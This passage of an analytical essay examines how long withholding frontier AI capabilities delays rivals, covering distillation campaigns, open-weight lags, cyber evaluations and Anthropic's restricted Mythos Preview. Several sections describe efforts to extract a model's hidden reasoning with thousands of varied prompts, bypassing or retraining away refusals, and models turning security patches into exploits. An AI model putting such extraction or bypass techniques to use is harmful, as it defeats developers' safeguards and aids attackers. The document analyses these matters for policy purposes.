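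Demonstrating a capability can lead a rival to start developing it sooner, even if the demonstration reveals no technical detail. Suppose a project costs $200 million and would be worth $1 billion if it succeeded. A company that gives it a 10% chance of success expects to get back only $100 million, so it turns the project down. If another company then demonstrates the capability, the first company still does not know the method, but it may raise its estimate to 80%. It now expects to get back $800 million and starts at once.

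Publicity about what GPT-3 could do seems to have helped other developers follow it sooner. Cottier ranks this publicity first among the factors that sped them up, ahead of donated computing and free software. Dasgupta and Maskin's transistor example fits this pattern.

If this is right, staying silent about a capability would delay rivals longer than announcing it and restricting access. In the formula, silence increases *s* by the time rivals spend in doubt or working on something else. DeepMind's year of silence about Gopher suggests that a company can keep a major model out of public view for a while. But silence rules out selling the product, and it deprives defenders of the warning that Toner's adaptation buffer depends on.

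Knowing that a capability is possible helps only rivals who can act on that knowledge. Arbel and Tokson's own counterexamples are stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips with extreme ultraviolet light. Rivals have known about both for decades and still trail because they lack the factories, capital and practical manufacturing knowledge. GPT-3 was a milder case, since most organisations that were impressed by it could not afford to train a similar model.

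The main reply to the argument about o1 is that rivals were already working toward the same capability. The investment firm Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* describes combining language models with reinforcement learning as a long-standing goal of many leading laboratories. DeepSeek's researchers had published GRPO in early 2024, before o1 appeared. The speed of the response also suggests that rivals had a head start, since a team that started from nothing in mid-September would have struggled to build a competitive model by January.

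This makes it unlikely that silence about o1 would have delayed reasoning models by many years, but it does not show that the delay would have been negligible. In early 2020, Google and DeepMind had everything they needed to build GPT-3 but had not committed to building it. Running a small experiment with reasoning is likewise very different from deciding to spend heavily on it. A delay of some months fits the evidence on both sides, though nobody has measured it.

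### Lags between closed developers since o1

More recent figures cover general ability instead of single breakthroughs. The table shows how long each new top score on Epoch AI's index stood before another company matched it. It counts only matches by companies that kept the matching model's parameters private.

| Model with a new top score | Released | First match by another closed developer | Lag (days) |
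|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 Sep 2024 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 165 |
| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 104 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 Mar 2025 | o3 | 16 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 216 |
| o3-pro | 10 Jun 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 161 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 103 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 Dec 2025 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 126 |
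| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 112 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 Mar 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 96 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 Apr 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 47 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | None by 1 Sep 2026 | More than 84 |

The twelve completed lags range from 16 days to about seven months, with a median of 3.4 months. Individual lags are less reliable than the median. The longest lag, for o3, would have been 84 days instead of 216 if xAI's Grok 4 had scored 0.15 points higher. The uncertainty in a typical score spans several points, and the best models have gained about 14 points a year since o1, so an error of two points moves a date by nearly two months.

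The index also compares only released models, so it does not show what companies have internally. A rival may have matched a score weeks before it released its model, or may have held back a better one. For instance, the list does not include the restricted Claude Mythos Preview.

### From lags to delays

When nobody holds back, the lag is the distance between the leader's date and the next rival's. Call it *L*. If the same rival would still come next after the leader withholds the capability, the delay formula becomes

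delay = *L* + *s* − *r*.

As before, *s* is the time the rival loses by not seeing the leader's work, and *r* is the time it gains from the leader's absence.

When a developer announces a model but restricts access, *s* is fairly small because rivals already know that the model works. The public then waits roughly *L* for another company to release an equivalent, and since o1 that wait has ranged from a few weeks to seven months. A developer that never builds the model, or builds it in secret, can cause a longer delay. Cottier's range of one to 18 months for GPT-3 gives a rough idea of how much longer, but it comes from one case in which few companies could afford to compete.

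These figures apply to general ability, which every frontier developer is trying to improve. A specialised skill that rivals have no plans to develop could remain undeveloped for much longer, as Clancy's reasoning about neglected ideas suggests. A long lag helps only a company that is ahead. OpenAI set ten of the thirteen top scores in the table, Google two and Anthropic one, while Meta and xAI set none.

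## Copying through model outputs, publications, staff and theft

Instead of developing everything itself, a follower can train on the leader's outputs (distillation), read the leader's papers, hire its researchers or steal its files. Any time the follower loses when it can no longer do these things is part of *s* in the delay formula. Most of the evidence concerns distillation.

### How distillation works

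The follower starts by sending many prompts to the stronger model and saving the replies. Toner (2026) described this in testimony to the US Senate as one of several ways to produce training data automatically. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has worked on open models, wrote in an August 2026 note, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, that good prompts are often harder to get than good replies. Lambert estimates that a typical collection contains around a million prompts.

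The follower then filters the replies. Automatic checks like those DeepSeek used for R1 can pick out correct mathematics and working code, and another model can grade the rest.

Next, the follower trains its own model, the student, to reproduce the replies that remain. Let *p*(*y*ₜ) be the probability that the student gives to the *t*-th word of a saved reply after seeing the prompt and all the earlier words. Training lowers

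loss = −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ),

which is small when the student would probably have written the same reply. In the original technique of 2015, the student also learned the probabilities that the stronger model, the teacher, gave to the alternatives. Companies that sell access to a model don't reveal enough for this, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a February 2026 article also by Lambert, points out. Their rivals have only the text.

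After distillation, the student model usually goes through reinforcement learning, in which it learns from its own attempts at problems. A rival's outputs can't replace those attempts, but distillation can help the student get started, because a model that never solves a problem earns no reward and learns nothing from it. Suppose the student makes 16 attempts at each problem, as in DeepSeek's method. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, it will solve about 15% of the problems at least once. If distillation first raises that chance to 20%, it will solve about 97% of them at least once.

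*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, argues that the large gains come from this last stage and that distillation only makes the stage cheaper to begin. DeepSeek's work on R1 showed that a model can begin it without distillation.

### What the student learns

Early models trained on another model's outputs picked up its style more than its ability. In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley reported in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that small models trained on ChatGPT's replies impressed human raters but improved little on tasks the replies did not cover.

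A student model can learn much more from another model's written-out reasoning than from its final answers alone. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a small open-weight model, Llama-3.2-3B, on reasoning from three commercial models. The small model then scored 52% to 55% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 3% when trained only on questions and final answers. On the harder MATH test, it scored 12% to 16%, compared with 11%. Before any of this training, the model scored below 1% on GSM8K, which suggests that it was not giving answers in the expected format, so part of the large gain on that test may come from learning the format.

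Training a model on answers alone can make it worse. In *DistillGuard* (2026), a model's score on a mathematics test fell from 68.4% to 31.4% after training on a stronger model's answers with the reasoning removed. With the reasoning included, it scored 67.8%, so it still gained nothing in mathematics. The model was already capable and came from the same family as the stronger one.

The student model's size also affects how well distillation works. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 scored 72.6% on the AIME, close to R1's 79.8%, while a 1.5-billion-parameter one scored 28.9%. Epoch AI adds that small distilled models often recall facts poorly, and that some of their success may come from training aimed at particular benchmarks. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that a student that matches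 its teacher on one test has not necessarily kept the teacher's other abilities. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) reports that distillation made students worse at some tasks.

A student can also gain abilities that its training data barely mentions, and it does not inherit the teacher's safeguards. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) says the company's own experiments found that distillation from a frontier model can help a student reach dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about either subject. Anthropic's explanation is that general reasoning improves performance on nearly every task.

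The White House has said that unauthorised copies "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this is no longer consistently true, and gives the cybersecurity skills of the Chinese model GLM 5.1 as a counterexample. A distilled model can overtake the model it copied because its reinforcement learning continues after the copying ends. According to Interconnects, Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet model was once ahead of the larger Opus, partly because it had learned so well from Opus.

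### The campaigns reported in 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that others were distilling their models without permission. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek had hidden its access by going through other companies' services. Lawfare reported that Google described an attack that sent 100,000 queries to its Gemini model.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) makes the most detailed accusation. It says three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers used proxy services that resell it. They mostly wanted Claude's reasoning, its coding and its ability to use software tools over many steps.

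Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, payment patterns and data attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

Anthropic's later figures were much higher. In June, it told US lawmakers that operators linked to Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks (Uren, 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*). Anthropic's September report named seven Chinese developers.

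| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Zhipu | – | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count |
| SenseTime | – | No count |

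These are Anthropic's own minimum counts, and *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report by the US policy group SCSP, cautions that nobody has independently verified the February and June figures. Not every exchange becomes a training example. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected.

Anthropic also reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's replies and kept copies for training. This gave them realistic prompts. Data vendors sold SenseTime records of other people's conversations with Claude. Uren describes a grey market in which Chinese users pay 70% to 90% less than the official price, partly because resellers also sell the logs. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026)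 considers these bought conversations harder to stop than direct attacks.

The US government took up the complaint in April, when a White House memo accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) quoted the official Michael Kratsios as saying that distillation let them appear to match American models at a fraction of the cost. The day before the memo, a House committee had unanimously approved a bill to identify and punish the practice, according to CNAS (2026). In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six companies. Five were also on Anthropic's lists, and the sixth was StepFun.

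Chinese replies have mostly disputed the motive behind the accusations. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Chen and Zhang (2026) quoted Tian Feng, who called distillation a common industry technique and the accusations attempts to "kick away the ladder". Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later. Alibaba did not answer the newspaper's request for comment. By September, China was warning of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

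### How much of followers' progress comes from copying

There is no sound estimate of how much the Chinese companies gained from distillation. The security agencies called it the core of the companies' strategy and cited the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But the number of exchanges with a model measures how hard a company tried to copy it, and the company may have gained little.

Some of the agencies' details are also doubtful. Their list of models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 includes GPT-5, which came out seven months after R1. Later updates to DeepSeek's models may explain part of the mismatch. The agencies also say Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on significant amounts of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3, given the dates.

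In a February article, Lambert assessed how useful the copied data could be. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per exchange, Moonshot and MiniMax would have collected 150 billion to 400 billion tokens between them. That is plenty, since the open model Olmo 3 used about 20 billion at the same stage of training. Lambert judged DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible, but that judgment is out of date because Anthropic later counted 80 times as many from DeepSeek in two weeks. In August, Lambert still thought that distillation was becoming less important as companies did more reinforcement learning. By contrast, Cheung (2026) reviews Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* and calls distillation essential to the rise of Chinese models.

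Epoch AI comes closest to quantifying the savings from distillation. It weakly guesses that a company can use distillation to approach broad frontier ability with several times less computation, though probably not ten times less. The savings appear to depend heavily on the ability being copied. Learning from R1 appeared to cut the computation needed several-fold on a science test and more than a hundredfold on a mathematics test.

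A saving in computation can be turned into time. Suppose distillation cuts the computation a follower needs by a factor of *k*, and the follower's effective computing power, counting both more chips and better algorithms, grows by a factor of *g* each year. Without distillation, it would reach the same level later by

ln *k* / ln *g* years.

If *g* is 10, a threefold saving corresponds to 5.7 months and a fivefold saving to 8.4 months. These illustrative figures are for the delay from losing distillation altogether. A developer that withholds one model removes only what that model would have added to the others still on sale.

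A controlled experiment could measure how much time and computation a company saves by training on a rival's outputs. The company would start with two copies of the same pretrained model. It would train one on the rival's outputs and the other on the best substitutes, such as solutions by human experts, then put both through the same reinforcement learning. The saving would be the extra time and computation the second copy needs to match the first on unfamiliar tests. The company would have to repeat this for each important ability. It would also have to remove AI-written text from the original training data, since the web now contains so much of it.

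A follower that loses access to another developer's model will look for substitutes. Western developers pay specialist firms billions of dollars for experts' worked solutions. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* reports that China has no comparable industry but predicts that one would appear if companies needed it, and concludes that losing access to American models would be a temporary setback. It also predicts that independent developers would suffer more than those inside large technology companies, which have data from their other businesses. As evidence, it noted that Anthropic had not caught any of the large companies distilling. Anthropic has since accused Alibaba and Xiaomi of doing so, and Alibaba's campaign was the largest Anthropic had measured.

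### When rivals cannot query the model

Distilling a model requires access to its outputs. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Claude Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the public. The more a follower relies on distillation, the more withholding a model delays it. Suppose one follower would match a new model four months after its release if it could use the outputs, and nine months after if it could not. Withholding the model would delay that follower by five months. A follower that relies on its own reinforcement learning might need six months with the outputs and seven without, a delay of only one month.

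Slowing down copying mostly affects how soon a capability becomes widely available. The companies accused of distilling are behind the frontier and are seldom the next to reach a new capability, so slowing them down does not change when the next frontier developer reaches it. In the earlier example with developers A, B and C, if C depends on copying A, A's restraint slows C, but B still reaches the capability three months after A would have. If B then sells its model, C can copy that instead, so one developer's restraint holds back copying only until another sells something comparable. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) adds that well-resourced actors have other options, such as buying access through intermediaries or stealing the model, so restrictions may delay poorer users for longer than they delay the organisations that cause most concern.

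Withholding a model also gives less protection against copying when the developer sells a related model. A follower can copy the related model's general reasoning, then use reinforcement learning to build the specialised skill that the developer withheld. Anthropic similarly claimed in its June letter that Alibaba's copying of publicly available Claude models would help Chinese companies reach Mythos Preview's cyber abilities sooner. The claim is consistent with Anthropic's experiments, but the company also campaigns for tighter controls on China and has an interest in making the threat look large.

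Safeguards on a withheld model's public sibling help a little against copying. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu tried to copy the cyber skills of Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable public model at the time. Fable's safeguards hindered the attempt, and Zhipu gave up. Its staff then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged the safeguards on both to be weaker.

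Followers also use released models as assistants. Alibaba used Claude to help build its training infrastructure and research new model designs. Withholding a model denies rivals this help, even if they wouldn't have trained on its output.

### What hiding the reasoning adds

A developer that sells a model can still make it harder to copy by hiding its chain of thought. In *The Distillation Game*, student models learned less from summaries of the reasoning than from the full text, though usually more than from answers alone. Lambert says data without the reasoning would be very hard to train on. Google at first showed Gemini's reasoning to users but later hid it, and Interconnects suspects the company feared distillation.

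Hiding a model's reasoning works only if prompts can't get the model to reveal it. Anthropic describes one developer that tried to make Claude disclose its reasoning with more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique. Nearly all failed, but the developer then used the successful ones in a larger campaign. Others asked Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind a finished answer. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning, encrypts the original and limits how new customers can edit the preceding conversation. The security agencies suggest going further by subtly altering replies to suspected copiers.

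All this makes copying slower and more expensive, but the companies in the table collected reasoning from models even though their developers were already hiding it. Hiding a model's reasoning is therefore a much weaker barrier to copying than not releasing the model.

### Publications, staff and theft

Developers learn methods from each other's publications. Epoch AI recounts that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had made little information public. Leading developers also learn from followers this way. After DeepSeek released R1, Meta reportedly set up teams of engineers to work out its techniques, according to Arbel and Tokson.

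Researchers who change jobs take unpublished knowledge with them, including which experiments failed. Epoch AI cites moves from OpenAI to the French company Mistral AI, but notes that people also move towards the companies with the most computing power. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs. Staff moves may therefore help the leaders as much as the followers.

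A rival that steals a model's parameters gets all of its abilities without a training run. Arbel and Tokson mention at least one known breach in which an intruder took proprietary data from a major AI company, and warn that others may have gone unnoticed. Keeping a model off the market does not prevent theft, because its parameters are still on the developer's servers.

Each depth of withholding therefore blocks different routes:

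| Route | Not trained | Kept inside the company | Restricted release | Released with the method hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked unless a selected user leaks or sells outputs | Slowed |
| Publications | Blocked if the developer also keeps the idea to itself | Blocked if it publishes nothing | Blocked if it publishes only results | Blocked for whatever it leaves out |
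| Staff moves | Open for ideas and plans only | Open | Open | Open |
| Theft | No model to steal, though plans and research remain | Open | Open | Open |

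## How far open-weight models trail the leaders

Several companies that copy or rebuild the leaders' work, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu, publish their models' parameters. Once an open-weight model matches a withheld one, anyone with enough computing power can use the capability without permission. The lag between the best closed models and the best open ones therefore shows roughly how long a capability would stay out of general use if every closed developer restricted it.

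### How to measure a lag

To measure a lag, take an open model's score, find the first closed model that scored at least as high, and count the days between the two releases. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. Moonshot published the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September, so the lag was 64 days. Raschka's other examples range from about two months to six:

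| Open-weight model | Developer | Parameters published | Lag at release (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 |

After an open model comes out, its lag grows by a day every day until a better open model replaces it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release and 93 days behind by 3 December. If its successor arrives 90 days after K3.1 Pro's release, the lag will have reached 154 days and averaged 109. Averages over time are therefore longer than lags on release day, even for the same models.

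### General ability

In October 2025, Epoch AI compared when open and closed models had reached each score on its Capabilities Index since January 2023. Open models were 3.5 months behind on average (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3 months), but at times they were not behind at all. For example, Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model on Epoch AI's index until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024, although it was 71 days behind on the index Raschka used.

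Epoch AI estimated the lag again in May 2026, using a different method. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. This rule is generous to open models, since one counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in as few as 5% of re-estimates of the scores. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months. The increase from the earlier estimate of three months to four may come from the change of method, and four months is within the earlier estimate's margin of error.

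Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reached a similar figure, 4.4 months, from data on the length of the tasks models can complete. The research organisation METR measures this length by the time a skilled person would need. The length of task closed models can complete has doubled every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means the best closed models can do tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)) as the best open ones. Mozilla found that open models' task lengths were doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months.

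Other results suggest that open models are falling further behind. A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks set thresholds on each test, usually five percentage points apart, and measured how long after the first closed model the first open one crossed each threshold. Open models were four to six months behind on the nine tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on the eight private tests, whose questions developers are not supposed to see. In both groups, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

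### Cybersecurity

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for the government. In July 2026, its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months in cyber capabilities. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

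The four-month figure comes from short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. AISI used 70 of its 96 tasks so it could compare the results with older ones. Of these, 18 were for people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and only eight for experts. Each model had five attempts at every task. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both released that February. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

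The seven-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. One network has about 20 machines, and an attacker must complete 32 steps in sequence. AISI estimates this would take a human expert around 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out nearly seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months before it and was not at the frontier of cyber ability even at release.

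AISI gives less weight to the network results because it has fewer networks than tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of what it is doing during a long task. The networks had no active defenders, so success there does not show that a model could break into a well-protected company. AISI may also have slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

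CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, also judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open model at its release, but found it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Both assessments can be true, because a model can match what the leaders sold four months ago and still be far behind what they sell today if they have improved quickly since.

Zhipu published a stronger model, GLM-5.3, in August. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported in October that GLM-5.3 scored as well on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity tests as closed models had six to seven months earlier. That lag is at the long end of AISI's range, but the two organisations used different tests, so the results do not show that the lag grew between July and October.

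### Why the figures differ

Developers can train for public tests, either deliberately or by accident because the questions are all over the web. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, plausibly because open-model developers work harder to raise public scores. If so, the lag in ordinary work is longer than three or four months.

The private figures are also biased. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through another host instead of the developer's own service, and some hosts run models slightly worse than the developer does. Some of the tests are also not fully private. OpenAI had access to material from one of them, which may have raised closed models' scores and made the lag look longer. The true lag is probably somewhere between the public and private results.

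All these measurements leave out closed developers' unreleased models, which Epoch AI gives as another reason its estimate may be too low. If a company finishes a model in January and releases it in March, and an open model matches it in July, the published lag is four months, but the open model arrived six months after the closed one was finished. Six months is the relevant figure for a developer that wants to know how long defenders could prepare if it gave them its model as soon as it was finished.

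The lag also varies by capability. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs of half-built IKEA pieces. An average over many capabilities can hide a much longer lag in the one a developer is considering withholding.

A lag at one level of ability also does not predict how long the next level will take. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives the example of GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on another Artificial Analysis index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60, and the 3.4-month lag does not show when an open model would reach that score. A level that no open model has reached has no completed lag, so analyses that count only completed lags leave it out. Suppose closed models reach three levels in January, February and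 March, and open models reach the lower two in May and July. The completed lags are four and five months. If nobody has published a match for the third level by December, that lag is already nine months and still growing, but the average of completed lags is still 4.5 months.

AISI likewise cautions that its estimated lag of four to seven months does not predict how soon open models will repeat the gains of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In April 2026, those two models made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that the institute had seen. Almost all the closed models in these comparisons were also commercially available, and a model that nobody outside the developer can query should take longer to match.

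An open model can be dangerous even when it trails the leaders by a long way. GLM-5.3 was months behind on Epoch AI's cyber index, but it could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. It did this for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Once open models have passed the level at which a capability becomes dangerous, the size of the closed models' lead matters less.

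Most people can't run the largest open models on their own computers. Kimi K3.1 Pro has more parameters than any other open model, according to the Chinese state media article *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily Online, 2026). Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip matched the frontier within a year. But an attacker can rent larger machines cheaply. At the developers' advertised prices, one long run on AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

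### Why an open release ends withholding for good

Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, it can no longer restrict or withdraw the model. AISI points out that people can copy and redistribute the files and run them on private machines that nobody monitors.

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has a model's parameters can train it further to remove the refusals, often easily. AISI mostly didn't need to do this with the open models it tested. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, and the testers just asked again. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests. The paper also compared the model's ability to build complete attacks with that of Mythos Preview.

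Further training can restore abilities as well as remove refusals. Anthropic could try to weaken the cyber skills of Claude Opus 4.7 because its customers can't retrain the model at will. An open-weight developer that suppressed the same skills would have to assume somebody would train them back in, for far less money than building a model from scratch.

Developers can make this harder by leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data. The 2025 study *Deep Ignorance* tested this by training language models on data from which text related to biological weapons had been filtered. These models knew much less about the subject than models trained on unfiltered data, but did about as well on unrelated tests. Under further training, they also recovered the missing knowledge much more slowly than models whose developers had added safeguards at the end of training.

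Filtering offers only partial protection, though, because the models could still use dangerous information if a user supplied it in the prompt or gave them a search tool. It also works better against biological weapons than against hacking. Building a biological weapon requires specialised facts that a developer can remove from the training data without much loss. Hacking draws on the general programming skill that many customers want from a model, so filtering would probably either fail or ruin the product.

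Filtering also limits only the models of developers that do it. As in the unilateralist's curse, the least cautious open-weight developer decides for everyone whether a capability is released, and nobody can reverse that decision if it turns out to be a mistake.

### Whether developers still publish their best models

All these lags depend on some developer near the frontier continuing to release its models openly. In late 2026, the leading Chinese open developers were still doing so. Moonshot published the full parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and a month later it was the best open model in the world. Zhipu at first held back GLM-5.3's parameters to complete safety work (Abdullahi, *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). The delay was short, and Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, dates the open release to August. Alibaba has been more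 selective. It has published many Qwen models, but Epoch AI lists Qwen 3.6 Plus, from spring 2026, as available only through the company's own service.

American companies have mostly published weaker models than the ones they sell. In August 2025, OpenAI released the open model gpt-oss-120b two days before GPT-5. On Epoch AI's index, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8 and GPT-5 scores 150. That 9.2-point gap is wider than the average gap of eight points between the best open and closed models in early 2026. Meta, whose Llama models used to lead the open field, kept the parameters of Muse Spark private in April 2026. Some American companies have since moved back towards openness. Mozilla reported in September that a major American laboratory had returned to open weights, and Amazon published Ergo on 1 December.

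Chinese releases make the lag much shorter. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier, and Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. If American companies alone had published their models, the lag that day would have been about six months instead of three.

Chinese companies have commercial reasons to keep publishing their models' parameters. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it did not have enough computing power to serve them. Publishing the parameters lets other companies run the model on their own chips, so it can reach more users than Moonshot could serve alone. Moonshot would have less reason to publish if it obtained enough chips to serve its customers itself.

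Governments could also change the pattern, but they had not done so by the end of 2026. Mozilla recounts that the US government debated banning open models over the summer and decided against it. In October, China's commerce ministry proposed requiring companies to get approval before sharing frontier models abroad. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) calls the alarm about this overblown, because the draft would automatically approve open-source technology. It adds that many observers take the proposal more seriously, since a government with an approval system could later start refusing approval.

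## The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

We can check these lags against a real decision to withhold, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview. On 7 April 2026, the company announced the model and, instead of selling it, gave it to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. Members used it to look for flaws in important software, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million worth of free use. OpenAI came close to matching the model within three weeks, and Zhipu did so with an open-weight model within five months.

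### Why Anthropic held the model back

Breaking into a computer system usually requires finding a flaw in some software and then building an exploit, a program or input that uses the flaw to do something the owner never allowed. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats these two skills separately. Mythos Preview had both, but Anthropic worried more about its ability to build exploits. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) said the model could turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and then assemble a complete one, and they called this ability one of the primary reasons for avoiding a general release.

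Fasano and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, recalled that the pace of AI progress suggested many other models would eventually have the same ability as Mythos Preview. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Glasswing aimed to find and patch problems before users of the next generation of models found them. Toner recommends this kind of adaptation buffer.

Mythos found far more software flaws than earlier AI models had. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* says that an AI model first found a previously unknown flaw in 2024, and that reported counts stayed in single or double digits through most of 2025. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, found more than 500. Anthropic then reported that Mythos had found thousands of high-severity or critical flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Fasano and colleagues say that Glasswing's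 defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

Outside testers also saw a large improvement. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

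### How quickly OpenAI caught up

On 30 April, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview. In this comparison, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 71.4% of the expert tasks and Mythos Preview on 68.6%. GPT-5.5 finished the network attack in two of ten attempts, one fewer than Mythos Preview. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 to the public on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement.

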